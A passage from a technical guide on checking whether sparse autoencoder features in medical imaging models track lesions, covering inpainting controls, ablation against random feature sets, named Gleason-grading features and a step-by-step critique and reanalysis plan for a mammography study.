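Inpainting a lesion also changes the image's texture and can leave a faint seam, so a drop in activation alone doesn't show that the feature responds to the lesion. The researcher also needs a control edit of the same shape, made with the same tool on healthy tissue elsewhere in the image. Suppose four features are active on a breast mass. The table gives each one's highest activation in the relevant area.

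| Feature responds to | At the mass, original image | At the mass, after erasing it | At the mass, after the control edit elsewhere | At the control site, before and after that edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masses | 3.0 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 0.1, 0.1 |
| Breast tissue | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0, 1.9 |
| Unedited images | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1, 0.1 |
| Fine image grain | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.0, 0.4 |

Erasing the mass sharply lowers three of the four activations. A useful summary over *n* images is the average gap between the control edit and the erasure, where *a* is the highest activation inside the reference region:

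$$G=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(a_j^{\text{control}}-a_j^{\text{erased}}\right)$$

The gap is 2.6 for the mass feature and 0.1 for both the tissue feature and the feature that drops after any edit. The grain feature has a gap of 1.6, and only the last column shows that it isn't specific to the mass, because inpainting healthy tissue lowers its activation just as much as erasing the mass does.

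In a transformer, the researcher should also record the highest activation anywhere in the image. If removing the mass lowers this maximum, but activation inside the reference region is low both with and without the mass, the feature responds to the mass but activates in a cell outside that region.

#### Evidence that the controls matter

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, used these controls on models that answer questions such as "Is there a polyp?" about colonoscopy pictures, chest X-rays, breast ultrasounds and CT or MRI scans. Gurram tested the models' answers rather than single features, but the edited images would work equally well for testing features.

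Gurram trained one model with erased lesions but without control edits. The model classified 43.2% of 125 intact lesions as absent after a different inpainting tool had altered healthy tissue elsewhere in the image, because it had learned to associate editing with the absence of a lesion. Adding control edits to the training reduced this rate to 16.0%, or to 23.2% when the training also included lesions copied into healthy images.

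Most medical models have never trained on inpainted images, so they are less likely to have learned to associate edits with health, but an edit can still affect their activations. Gurram fitted a linear classifier to the features of a general-purpose image encoder that had not trained on the edits. The classifier distinguished images with a control edit from untouched images with an AUROC of 0.60, and images with an erased lesion from images with a control edit with an AUROC of 0.86. The encoder's features therefore reflected both the editing and the missing lesion, but the missing lesion much more clearly.

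A control edit far from the lesion still differs from erasure in one way, because only erasure changes tissue at the lesion's location. Gurram's *ring control* alters a ring of equal area that starts two pixels outside the lesion and leaves the lesion intact. With an inpainting tool used in the model's training, the model reported 7.7% of lesions as absent after a ring edit and 4.2% after a distant one, a difference that could be due to chance. With a tool not used in training, the figures were 20.3% and 12.6%. Among lesions that both this model and its untrained version had detected before the edit, the ring edit made the model report 12 of 17 as absent on chest X-rays, but only 2 of 91 on ultrasound, colonoscopy and brain MRI images. Validating an inpainting tool on another kind of image therefore doesn't show that it is reliable on chest X-rays.

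Two further edits test whether the response is reversible and graded. When Gurram pasted the original lesion pixels back into the erased image, the model denied only 7.0% of lesions. When half of each lesion was missing, it denied 19.6%. A lesion feature's activation should likewise recover when the lesion is restored and fall partway when part of the lesion is missing.

#### Whether the lesion is really gone

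Two trainee physicians looked at a sample of Gurram's images without knowing which had been edited. They could hardly tell edited images from unedited ones (AUROC 0.54 to 0.55), so the edits looked realistic. But when the finding had been erased, they still reported it in 54.7% of their readings. Some of these reports may be false alarms, which trainees also make on healthy images. Others probably reflect signs that the inpainting left behind, such as displaced tissue around a tumour. Gurram concludes that the readings support the erasures only for colonoscopy.

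If the erasure is incomplete, a feature that stays active may be responding correctly to what remains of the lesion, so the researcher should calculate the gap only on images where a radiologist confirms that the lesion is gone. Repeating the test with a second inpainting tool also helps, because the result can depend on the tool. Gemini 4 Argon reported seeing 32.8% of erased lesions with one tool and 8.8% with another. The second tool leaves smooth patches, which the model detected as edits.

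Some findings can't be erased this way. Gurram excluded lesions that covered more than 20% of the image, because inpainting can't reliably replace that much of it. To erase cardiomegaly, a program would have to draw a smaller heart and the lung that the enlarged heart had hidden. For findings like this, normal anatomy from other patients remains the better comparison.

#### Inserting a lesion

The reverse edit copies a real lesion into a healthy image. Its main advantage is that the researcher chooses the location. A feature that tracks where masses usually occur is already active in the upper outer breast before the insertion, and it stays inactive when the mass is inserted somewhere unusual. A feature that detects masses should respond to the inserted mass in both places. As a control, the researcher inserts a patch of healthy tissue of the same size from the same donor image, blended in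 the same way. The researcher should match the breast density of donor and recipient, because a pale patch in a dark breast can activate a feature whether or not it contains a mass.

### What SAE-Rad's generated X-rays show

An SAE trained on one vector per image has no activation map, but Abdulaal and colleagues found another way to connect its features with places in the image. Their system, SAE-Rad, has 49,152 features, computed from the class token of a chest X-ray model. They also trained a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a picture step by step, to generate X-rays from class tokens. They then took these steps for a chosen feature:

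1. Compute the class token of a real X-ray and encode it with the SAE.
2. Set the feature to 15, leave all the others unchanged, and decode the result into a new class token, with a correction for the SAE's reconstruction error.
3. Generate an X-ray from this token.
4. Set the feature to 0 and generate another X-ray.
5. Subtract one picture from the other, and treat the pixels that changed as the feature's region.

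When Abdulaal and colleagues raised a pacemaker feature, a pacemaker appeared in the generated X-ray. Raising a cardiomegaly feature enlarged the heart. This suggests that the cardiomegaly feature carries information about heart size, which an activation map can't show. A feature that only indicated the presence of a heart would add little to an image that already contains one.

The changed pixels show where the diffusion model draws something when it receives the altered token, not which pixels of the original X-ray activated the feature. Suppose a feature responds to the lettering on portable X-rays, which are more common among sick patients with enlarged hearts. A diffusion model trained on such X-rays may have learned to draw a larger heart when this feature's activation is high. The changed region would then lie over the heart, even though the feature responds to lettering in a corner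 of the film.

The pictures also can't show that a diagnosis depends on the feature, since the diffusion model is a separate network that isn't used to make the diagnosis. The evidence is also weak, because Abdulaal and colleagues picked the two features by looking at their most activating images and judged the results by eye. Their pictures are 128 pixels wide, so a nodule 20 pixels wide in a 1024-pixel-wide X-ray would shrink to 2.5 pixels.

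A researcher could turn the method into a proper test by starting from X-rays that have a reference region and lowering the feature from its actual value to 0. The researcher can then measure how much the changed pixels overlap the reference region and compare that with the overlap for randomly chosen features. The pictures generated with and without the change have to start from the same random noise, or they will differ for reasons unrelated to the feature. To check for the lettering problem, the researcher can paste only the changed area into the original X-ray and run the result through the image model. A cardiomegaly feature should respond to the pasted heart, while a lettering feature should not.

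### Removing the feature from the model

Ablation leaves the image alone. If *x* is the activation vector at a cell, $z_k$ the activation of feature *k* there, and $d_k$ the direction that the SAE's decoder adds for this feature, the researcher replaces *x* with

$$x'=x-z_k\,d_k$$

in every cell and lets the rest of the model run as usual. This keeps all the other features and also the part of *x* that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Replacing *x* with the SAE's reconstruction minus the feature would add the reconstruction error to the effect, and a poor SAE can change a diagnosis on its own. Nakka's interventions on mammogram features, which the next section describes, are of this general type.

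If removing a mass feature lowers the average predicted probability of a mass from 0.80 to 0.50, the model may rely on that feature, or altering its activations may disrupt its predictions regardless of which feature is removed. Two comparisons help distinguish these explanations.

Researchers can compare how much removing a feature changes the mass output with how much it changes other outputs. If the predicted probability of a mass falls by 0.30 and that of calcification by only 0.02, the effect on the mass output is 15 times as large. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), which tests sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on small artificial models, calls this ratio *ablation specificity*. A ratio near 1 means that the removal affects all outputs about equally. Experiments that increase a feature instead of removing it can miss a real effect. In the same paper, one SAE feature pointed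 in the opposite direction to the concept it matched, so increasing it pushed the output below zero, where the model cuts values off, and the measured effect was exactly 0. A researcher who finds no effect should therefore check the feature's direction before concluding that the model doesn't use it.

The other comparison is with random sets of features, which need to have the same number of features as the set being tested and be active about as often. In an SAE with 2,048 features, of which 48 are active in a typical cell, 34 features chosen purely at random include on average only 0.8 active features per cell. Removing them changes almost nothing, so nearly any set of frequently active features would look important by comparison.

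A researcher who has activation maps can also remove the feature from only some cells. Suppose that removing the feature everywhere lowers the predicted probability of a mass by 0.30, but removing it only inside the reference region lowers that probability by 0.05. Most of the effect then comes from activations outside the mass, even if the feature's peak lies inside it. The feature could do well on both an overlap score and an ordinary ablation, although the model doesn't mainly use it as a sign of the mass at that location.

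### Named features for grading prostate cancer

The most thorough combination of overlap scores and ablation so far comes from pathology. Pathologists grade prostate cancer by the architecture of its glands. In Gleason pattern 3, the glands are separate and well formed; in pattern 4, they are fused, poorly formed or sieve-like (*cribriform*); and in pattern 5, few or no glands remain. *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis, November 2026) describes a grading system whose features are named with these terms.

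They divided microscope slides into cells 32 micrometres wide and computed a vector for each with an existing pathology model. They trained an SAE with 2,048 features on 4,048 biopsy slides, then continued its training on 812 small tissue samples, called cores, where three pathologists had each outlined the different architectures. In this stage, which they call alignment, they trained groups of features, kept small by a penalty, to predict what fraction of the three pathologists had marked a cell as, for example, cribriform. Three of the nine architectures were too rare to include. The other six had 69 features between them, some of which belong to more than one group.

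Summing a group's activations in each cell gives a map for that architecture. A separate grading network takes all 2,048 features, named and unnamed, as input and predicts the Gleason pattern in each cell.

#### Scores on pathologists the system had not seen

Different panels of three pathologists had outlined different cores. Zafeiriou and colleagues divided the panels into five groups and ran the alignment five times, leaving out a different group each time, so they could score every map against pathologists whose outlines weren't used to train it. They also calculated a *lift* on 203 held-out cores. This is the average share of pathologists' votes for an architecture, weighted by the features' activation, divided by the unweighted average. Lift is enrichment calculated with votes instead of a yes-or-no region.

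| Architecture | Features | AUROC on left-out panels | Range over seven runs | Lift | Features with their highest lift on this architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formed glands | 16 | 0.921 | 0.919 to 0.924 | 3.5 | 16 |
| Cribriform glands | 24 | 0.899 | 0.898 to 0.900 | 3.2 | 20 |
| Poorly formed and fused glands | 17 | 0.759 | 0.759 to 0.763 | 2.0 | 10 |
| Cords of cells | 15 | 0.949 | 0.947 to 0.950 | 5.0 | 14 |
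| Solid groups of cells | 12 | 0.943 | 0.938 to 0.946 | 4.1 | 3 |
| Comedonecrosis (dead tissue within a tumour gland) | 5 | 0.719 | 0.719 to 0.860 | 4.6 | 1 |

Four of the seven runs are alignments that started from the same SAE, and the other three are alignments that started from independently trained SAEs. Five of the six maps hardly changed across runs. This is reassuring because SAEs with different random seeds often learn different features, and it suggests that the map of a whole group can be stable even when its individual features are not. The exception is comedonecrosis, which has the fewest features and scores that depend heavily on the run.

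The last column shows how specific the names are. Nearly all the features for cords respond most to cords, but only 3 of the 12 for solid groups respond most to solid groups, which the AUROC of 0.943 for solid groups doesn't reveal. Zafeiriou and colleagues explain that cords, solid groups and comedonecrosis often occur together in the pathologists' outlines, so the three sets of features largely overlap.

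#### Removing the named features

For the ablation, Zafeiriou and colleagues set all named features for one Gleason pattern to zero and counted how many cells the grading network still assigned to that pattern. For comparison, they removed 20 random sets of unnamed features, each the same size as the named set and active about as often. They ran these comparisons on 100 of the 506 test slides.

| Pattern | Features removed | Change in calls, 506 slides | Change in calls, 100 slides | Range for 20 random sets, 100 slides |
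|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −97.6% | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% |
| 4 | 34 | −48.7% | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% |
| 5 | 20 | −89.9% | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% |

For every pattern, removing the named features had a larger effect than removing any of the random sets. With only 20 random sets, ranking first of 21 corresponds to a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048, so the size of the gap between the named and random effects is better evidence than the rank. The removals also had different effects on different patterns. Without the features for well-formed glands, the network called pattern 4 in 52% more cells and pattern 5 in 19% more. If the removal had just broken the network, its calls would probably not have shifted towards the higher grades.

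About half of the pattern 4 calls remained. Zafeiriou and colleagues attribute this to evidence in unnamed features, partly because one pattern 4 architecture was too rare to get its own group. The features that match the pathologists' outlines are therefore only part of what the network uses to recognise pattern 4.

A stricter control would also match where the random features are active. The 69 named features make up a median of 42% of the total activation in cells that the network classifies as tumour, compared with 12% in other tissue. A random set of unnamed features can be active equally often but mostly in normal tissue, so removing it can't eliminate many tumour classifications. Using random sets that are as active as the named features in the cells classified as tumour would show how much of the difference is due to the information in the named features and how much to the amount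 of input removed.

A large effect from removing a feature also doesn't confirm that its label is right. Removing the five features labeled comedonecrosis eliminated 65% of pattern 5 calls, but only one of the five responds most to comedonecrosis. The network depends on these features, probably as signs of pattern 5 in general.

The ablations all used a single alignment, so the seven runs are evidence that the maps are stable, but not that the removal effects are. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) uses photographs to show how the stability of removal effects could be tested. It pairs each feature with the most similar one in an SAE trained from another seed, removes each from the image model, and measures the distance between the two effects relative to the size of the first. Because the second SAE may have split the feature, the paper also tests removing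 several of that SAE's features together.

#### Features trained to match the annotations

Zafeiriou and colleagues adjusted the SAE until its features predicted the outlines, so a good match is what they trained it to produce. By contrast, a match in an SAE trained only to reconstruct activations would be a finding about the image model. The results on the left-out panels show that the match isn't just memorisation of particular cores or particular pathologists' habits, but they don't show whether the original SAE already had such features. To find that out, a researcher could use the alignment cores to pick the original SAE's best features, then score them on the same left-out panels.

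A test on biopsies from another hospital suggests that the features generalize. The cribriform map identified cribriform glands in these biopsies with an AUROC of 0.849, although no part of the system had used that hospital's cribriform labels. The 95% interval is wide (0.723 to 0.984) because the test included only 21 patients.

The grading network was also trained on the SAE's features from the start, so the ablation measures how much it depends on its own input. For a model trained without an SAE, the researcher has to subtract the feature from the activation vector as described above, and the effects may be smaller.

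### Well-aligned features and wrong diagnoses

The prostate study also shows that a feature can match the experts better than the model's output does. On 143 cores that the researchers left out of the alignment for this test, the combined map for pattern 5 matched each of five pathologists with an AUROC between 0.915 and 0.980. The grading network, which was trained on biopsies, reached only 0.599 to 0.689 on the same cores, even though it received every feature in the map.

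Chapagai and colleagues tested whether plausible saliency maps indicate which diagnoses are correct. Their maps located findings less well than radiologists did, with a hit rate of at most 0.575 against 0.888. They ran both of their NIH-trained models on 25,554 X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the models reported were false alarms, so a way to identify them would have been useful.

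The researchers measured plausibility by the map's enrichment within the chest. They compared it with the model's confidence, defined as the distance between its score and the threshold for reporting a finding. The table shows how well each measure separated the convolutional network's correct reports from its false ones. The last column gives the change in AUROC when they added enrichment to an error detector they had fitted at the NIH. That detector used the model's confidence and whether the model gave the same answer for the mirrored X-ray.

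| Site | Enrichment alone | Confidence alone | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |

For both models and all sites, the confidence intervals exclude an improvement of more than 0.011. Adding enrichment made the detector worse at Hanoi because the relation between concentration and error was reversed there. At the NIH, more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong after accounting for confidence, so the detector counted concentration as evidence of error, but at Hanoi concentrated maps were more often right. Refitting the detector with Hanoi labels corrected the sign but still produced no clear improvement. Keeping the more confident half of the Hanoi reports reduced the share of false ones from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced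 it to 50.3%.

A different mix of findings among the correct reports can cause such a reversal even if enrichment is unrelated to correctness within each finding. Suppose cardiomegaly maps are always more concentrated on the chest than effusion maps, and each hospital has 100 reports of each finding. If 40% of the cardiomegaly reports and 60% of the effusion reports are correct, enrichment has an AUROC of 0.40. If the percentages are swapped at another hospital, the AUROC there is 0.60. Chapagai and colleagues think much of their reversal arose this way, because enrichment was close to chance within most findings. Label quality may also have contributed, since some false alarms at the NIH were probably real findings missing from the reports.

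#### How far this applies to features

One reason for the weak result is specific to Grad-CAM. In the convolutional network, the class score *s* is a constant *b* plus a weighted sum of the channels' averages over the *N* cells of the grid. The full class activation map *M*, from which Grad-CAM keeps the positive part, uses the same channels and the same weights, so

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}M_i=N\,(s-b)$$

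On this network's 10-by-10 grid, a score 2 above the constant always gives a map that sums to 200, whether the activity is on the lesion or in a corner. The map only distributes evidence already in the score across the grid. A single SAE feature has no such fixed relation to the class score, so its activation could in principle add information that confidence lacks. For example, if a drain feature is active but a pneumothorax feature is not, a pneumothorax prediction might be a false alarm.

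But LIME and SHAP, two saliency methods that work differently, also failed to identify errors reliably, so the way Grad-CAM is calculated isn't the whole explanation. A feature can also give false alarms in plausible places. For example, an effusion feature might be active in 80% of patients with an effusion and 5% of those without. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have an effusion, it would be active in 80 patients with an effusion and 45 without. More than a third of its activations would then be false alarms, and they may lie at the base of the lung, as the correct ones do.

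Enrichment within the chest is also a much weaker requirement than overlap with a radiologist's outline, so the study doesn't show that overlap is unrelated to correctness. But nobody can calculate that overlap for a new patient, because no radiologist has drawn an outline yet, and a false alarm has no finding to outline. An alignment score describes a feature's behaviour over many past patients and is the same for every new patient, so it can't indicate which new diagnoses are wrong.

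The warning about new hospitals probably applies to features too. When Zafeiriou and colleagues graded the same biopsies from images made by three scanners, agreement with one pathologist (measured by weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.804 on the first scanner and 0.660 on another. The SAE's reconstruction error and number of active features were almost the same on both, so neither measure would have revealed the drop in agreement, but the named features' share of the activation in tumour cells fell from 38% to 31%. To find out whether such a shift can serve as a warning, a researcher would have to fit an error detector at one hospital, with and without the feature, and compare the two versions at others, as Chapagai and colleagues did for saliency maps.

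## A published mammography check worked through step by step

Nakka's 2025 study of mammograms scored individual SAE features against radiologists' boxes, then removed features from the model to see how its predictions changed. The model was Mammo-CLIP. In *Mammo-CLIP* (2024), Ghosh, Poynton and colleagues trained it to match 25,355 screening mammograms from Pittsburgh with their written reports. Nakka applied it to VinDr-Mammo in five steps:

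1. Choose the networks. One was the original image network, which the paper calls *pretrained*. The others were *fine-tuned* versions, which had further training to recognise either suspicious calcification or a mass. This training used a yes-or-no label for each image, but no boxes.
2. Train one SAE on the last layer of the network fine-tuned for calcification. It turns the 2,048 numbers at each cell into 16,384 features. Nakka used this SAE for all the networks.
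3. For each finding and network, average each feature's activation over every cell of every training image with the finding. Keep the ten features with the highest averages.
4. For each of these features, keep the part of the activation map above its 95th percentile and draw boxes around it.
5. Count a match when the IoU with a radiologist's box reaches 0.25, and calculate the feature's average precision.

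The paper calls the result mean average precision, although each number covers only one feature and one finding.

| Rank by mean activation | Calcification, fine-tuned | Calcification, pretrained | Mass, fine-tuned | Mass, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.256 | 0.057 | 0.295 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.053 | 0.316 | 0.019 |
| 3 | 0.005 | 0.027 | 0.308 | 0.029 |
| 4 | 0.007 | 0.085 | 0.286 | 0.053 |
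| 5 | 0.084 | 0.008 | 0.0 | 0.022 |
| 6 | 0.102 | 0.002 | 0.0 | 0.020 |
| 7 | 0.084 | 0.002 | 0.159 | 0.024 |
| 8 | 0.083 | 0.011 | 0.0 | 0.022 |
| 9 | 0.166 | 0.033 | 0.182 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 0.278 | 0.053 | 0.135 | 0.025 |
| Average | 0.107 | 0.033 | 0.168 | 0.028 |
| Features above 0.1 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

Each column has its own ranking, so the numbers in a row generally belong to different features.

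Average precision can't exceed recall, so the best mass feature matched at least 31.6% of the marked masses, and the best calcification feature matched at least 27.8% of the marked calcifications. Nakka chose the ten features without using the boxes, so that choice can't have inflated their scores. Picking the best of the ten afterwards does inflate the best scores.

The paper doesn't state whether the scores come from training or test images, how Nakka ranked the boxes, or whether boxes on normal mammograms count as false alarms. The last point could greatly change the scores, since false alarms on nine normal images per lesion image cut precision tenfold in the earlier worked example.

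### The text and the table disagree

Nakka reports in the text that seven of the ten calcification features activate strongly inside the marked region, and calls the alignment of the mass features weak. But in the table, the mass features have a higher average, a higher best score and more features above 0.1 than the calcification features. Lowering the threshold to 0.08 doesn't remove the conflict, because seven features of each type score above it.

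The count in the text refers to heat maps of example images, and the paper doesn't explain why it differs from the table. The table is better evidence because it uses a stated rule for what counts as a match, but someone would have to rerun the analysis to settle which finding has the better-aligned features.

Nakka links the weak mass alignment to the mass classifier's lower AUROC. With the SAE in place, the fine-tuned networks had an AUROC of 0.855 for masses and 0.979 for calcification. But in the table, the mass features were better aligned than the calcification features.

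The text also describes the fine-tuned scores as consistently higher than the pretrained ones. On average they are about three times as high for calcification and six times as high for masses, but the pretrained network scores higher at three of the ten ranks for each finding.

In the earlier Mammo-CLIP paper, Ghosh and colleagues used the same dataset and combined the image network's channels into one heat map per finding, with weights learned from sentences in reports. At the same percentile and IoU threshold, the better of their two networks scored 0.45 for masses and 0.25 for calcification. A single SAE feature slightly exceeded the calcification score, but no mass feature came near 0.45. The comparison is loose because the earlier method kept the image network frozen, whereas Nakka's best features come from networks fine-tuned on VinDr-Mammo labels.

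### A background feature near the top of the ranking

Nakka discusses two calcification features by number. Feature 13867 ranks first in the fine-tuned network and has an overlap score of 0.256. It became much more active on images with calcification after fine-tuning. Feature 15699 is active on images with and without calcification in both the pretrained and fine-tuned networks, and its heat map covers background. Its place in the paper's figure suggests it ranks second, which would make its overlap score 0.007.

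Ranking by mean activation favours features that are always on. It may also leave out features with higher overlap scores. The feature ranked tenth has the highest overlap score for calcification, so there is no reason to think that the eleventh or the fiftieth would score lower. Nakka calls the rule simple and suggests entropy or standard deviation as alternatives.

Nakka takes feature 15699 as evidence that the model partly relies on confounding features. But an active feature doesn't necessarily influence which images the model classifies as positive. Mammo-CLIP classifies with a single linear layer. If the network averages the grid before that layer, as networks of this type normally do, each feature's contribution is easy to calculate. Let *w* be the classifier's weights, *b* its constant, $d_k$ the SAE's decoder direction for feature *k*, and $\bar z_k$ the feature's average activation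 over the image. The logit, the number that the network converts into a probability, is then

$$\text{logit}=b+\sum_k (w\cdot d_k)\,\bar z_k$$

Suppose $w\cdot d_k$ is 2 for two features. The first feature's activation averages 0.5 on every image, so it adds 1.0 to every logit. Removing it lowers all the probabilities but doesn't change the order of the images, so the AUROC stays the same. The second feature's activation averages 0.6 on images with calcification and 0.1 on the others, so it adds 1.2 and 0.2 to their logits, respectively. Removing it removes a difference of 1.0 that helped the model tell the two groups apart.

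Feature 15699 could be of the first kind. It could also vary from image to image, for example with breast size, in which case it might affect the classification. Measuring its average activation on each image, and the change in AUROC when only this feature is set to zero, would help distinguish the two cases.

### Masses too small for the threshold

Mammo-CLIP takes images of 1520 by 912 pixels. *Mammo-FM* (Ghosh, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) gives a grid of 48 by 29 cells, or 1,392 in total, for the same type of network and image size. A threshold at the 95th percentile leaves about 70 cells.

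If these cells form one solid rectangle, their fixed area limits the IoU. A lesion has to cover at least 1.25% of the image, equivalent to a square about 132 pixels wide, to reach an IoU of 0.25. If the image spans 20 cm from top to bottom, that square corresponds to a mass about 17 mm across. The IoU for a 10 mm mass could not exceed 0.08.

A feature can escape this limit if its active cells form several separate groups, because each group gets its own smaller box. A feature active in fewer than 70 cells has a cutoff of zero, so it also gets a smaller box if the code keeps only values above the cutoff. A low score in the table could therefore come from a feature in the wrong place or from one in the right place but too broad. Reporting the hit rate alongside the average precision would distinguish these cases.

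### One SAE for three networks

Nakka trained the SAE only on the network fine-tuned for calcification, because training one for every network would take a lot of compute and sharing one makes the networks easier to compare. But the SAE's features are directions that suit that network's activations. The pretrained network may represent calcifications along other directions, which this SAE would mix together or miss. The pretrained network's lower scores could therefore mean that the SAE fits it poorly, that the network has less information about where the calcifications are, or both.

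There is some evidence against the first explanation. Replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction lowered the AUROC by less than 2% for both findings, in both the pretrained and fine-tuned networks. The SAE also wasn't trained on the mass network, yet that network has the highest average in the table. Neither fact is decisive. A reconstruction can preserve the information needed for classification while spreading it over many features, and the two fine-tuned networks may resemble each other more than either resembles the pretrained one.

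### Scores without a baseline

The paper reports no score for a fixed guess about where masses usually occur, for randomly chosen SAE features, or for a network with random weights. The pretrained network's mass features, which score between 0.018 and 0.053, offer only an informal comparison. A feature that scores 0.3 is therefore unlikely to be producing boxes at random, but a feature for dense tissue might also score higher than the pretrained network's mass features.

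The network's own channels are another useful baseline because they would show whether the SAE was needed. In the Mammo-CLIP paper, Ghosh and colleagues show examples in which channel 1305 locates a mass and channel 1150 locates calcifications. They picked these channels with the help of the report sentences and don't give a score for either. If channel 1305 also scored 0.3 under Nakka's procedure, we would still learn something about the network, but the SAE would have added little.

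### Removing aligned and unaligned features together

Nakka ran two interventions on a set of features that combines the top *k* for images with the finding and the top *k* for images without it. With *k* at 10, the set has between 10 and 20 features, depending on how much the two lists overlap. The first intervention sets every feature outside the set to zero, and the second sets every feature in the set to zero.

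Keeping only the top 10 features brought the AUROC almost back to its original value in several cases, and removing more than 10 lowered it sharply. The first result is more informative because it shows that a small set of features carries most of the information the classifier needs. Disruption can't explain this result, since the classifier still works after the intervention zeroes more than 16,000 other features.

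But the sets include both features that overlap with the boxes and features that don't. For calcification, three of the ten features for positive images have overlap scores of 0.007 or less, and the table has no scores for the features chosen from negative images. The effect could come entirely from the features that overlap well, or largely from the others. Nakka also removed the model's most active features, so the drop should be compared with the drop from removing matched random sets.

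### The claims that the evidence supports

Nakka's evidence supports an association between feature 13867 and calcification, at least on the training images. The same can't be assumed for the other features, because a feature can have a high average activation on positive images without being more active on them than on negative ones.

Some features in the fine-tuned networks support the location claim. The strongest support comes from the four mass features with scores between 0.286 and 0.316, and the calcification features ranked first and tenth. No part of the training used boxes, so these matches reflect what the networks learned from image labels, but they remain provisional until someone compares them with a location baseline. Six of the 20 fine-tuned features score below 0.01, so the claim doesn't extend to top-activating features in general.

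The study doesn't test specificity, so a mass feature might also be active on calcifications, dense tissue or in normal breasts. The interventions are good evidence that the classifier depends on a small group of features, but not that it depends on the ones that match the boxes.

Most of the paper's wording is compatible with this. In the abstract, Nakka writes only that top features "often tend to align" with the marked regions, and Nakka also states that some of them respond to background. Nakka goes further on the workshop poster, claiming that the top features align with the true regions in the fine-tuned models and that this explains why those models perform better. Fine-tuning raised both the overlap scores and the AUROC, but that doesn't show that one caused the other.

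### Later versions and follow-up work

Nakka revised the preprint once, in August 2025, and presented the study at a workshop in South Korea that September. In the paper, Nakka promises to release the code on the project page, *MammoSAE* (2025). In March 2026, the page described the method and training settings but had no link to code.

Mammo-FM, a study from the Mammo-CLIP team, is the closest follow-up. Ghosh and colleagues trained an SAE with 16,384 features on about 1.2 million cell vectors from a newer mammography model, then ranked the features by Shapley value. Here, a feature's Shapley value is the average change in a patient's predicted cancer risk when that feature is switched on, with the other features switched on in random order. Unlike mean activation, this measures influence on the output. However, a feature that adds the same amount to every patient's risk would still rank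 high, so the method wouldn't necessarily exclude a feature like 15699.

They also removed features one at a time and labelled each with the report sentence whose similarity to the image fell most. One sentence will always show the largest drop, so a label alone is weak evidence. They tested the SAE by checking whether its reconstructions could still be used to classify and detect masses and calcifications on VinDr-Mammo. That test evaluates all the features together, so it doesn't establish where any one of them is active.

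*Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025) compares how training data and fine-tuning affect the concepts that mammography networks learn. Its code and list of concepts are public, so a researcher could use them to propose names for features before comparing those features with radiologists' boxes.

### A reanalysis of the same data

A researcher repeating the study should start from the version of Mammo-CLIP trained only on the Pittsburgh images, because Ghosh and colleagues also trained one on VinDr-Mammo. VinDr-Mammo's training patients can be used for fine-tuning, SAE training and selection, and its test patients for scoring. In the Mammo-FM paper, Ghosh and colleagues count 584 patients with a mass and 220 with calcification among the dataset's 5,000 patients. If a fifth of each group are test patients, the test set has about 117 patients with a mass and 44 with calcification. A hit rate of 50% would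 then have a 95% interval of roughly 41% to 59% for masses and 36% to 64% for calcification, so small differences in hit rate between calcification features could easily be due to chance.

The steps below use mass features as the example.

| Step | Result that would strengthen the claim | Result that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Train separate SAEs on the pretrained and fine-tuned networks, with five random seeds each | Fine-tuned features still overlap better, with similar scores for every seed | The gap disappears, or only one seed gives a good feature |
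| 2. Rank features by how well their highest activation separates selection patients with and without a mass | The features with good overlap rank near the top | The best-separating features are mostly active away from the masses |
| 3. Score the top ten on test patients, with one cutoff per feature, separate results by lesion size, and breasts with no finding included | Precision and recall stay well above chance, and the features are rarely active in normal breasts | The features are about as active in normal breasts |
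| 4. Compare each feature with the average annotation, other patients' boxes and the network's 2,048 channels, using enrichment within the breast as well | The feature clearly beats all of them | The average annotation does as well, or a single channel does, which would make the SAE unnecessary |
| 5. Measure activity on calcifications, on dense tissue and at the same place in the other breast | Activity is high on masses and low elsewhere | Activity on dense tissue is nearly as high |
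| 6. Erase masses from the images, with control edits on healthy tissue | Activation falls only when the mass disappears | Any edit lowers it, or erasing the mass doesn't |
| 7. Remove the aligned features, the unaligned features and matched random sets separately | Removing the aligned features lowers the AUROC far more | The unaligned or random sets have as large an effect |

Steps 1 to 4 need only the existing images and boxes. For step 5, a radiologist has to confirm the comparison regions. The researcher should also leave out images with both a mass and a calcification, since findings that occur together can share features, as Zafeiriou and colleagues found. If no feature beats the average annotation in step 4, there is little point in editing images in step 6.

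In step 7, the formula for the logit allows a further test. Because the classifier averages over the *N* cells, feature *k*'s contribution divides exactly into a part from inside the radiologist's box *B* and a part from outside it:

$$(w\cdot d_k)\,\bar z_k=\frac{w\cdot d_k}{N}\Big(\sum_{i\in B} z_{k,i}+\sum_{i\notin B} z_{k,i}\Big)$$

Suppose a mass feature adds 1.5 to the logit on images with a mass. If 1.2 of that comes from inside the box and the feature adds only 0.1 on normal images, the model is using the feature as evidence of the mass at that location. If only 0.2 comes from inside the box, the model relies mostly on the feature's activity elsewhere in the breast.
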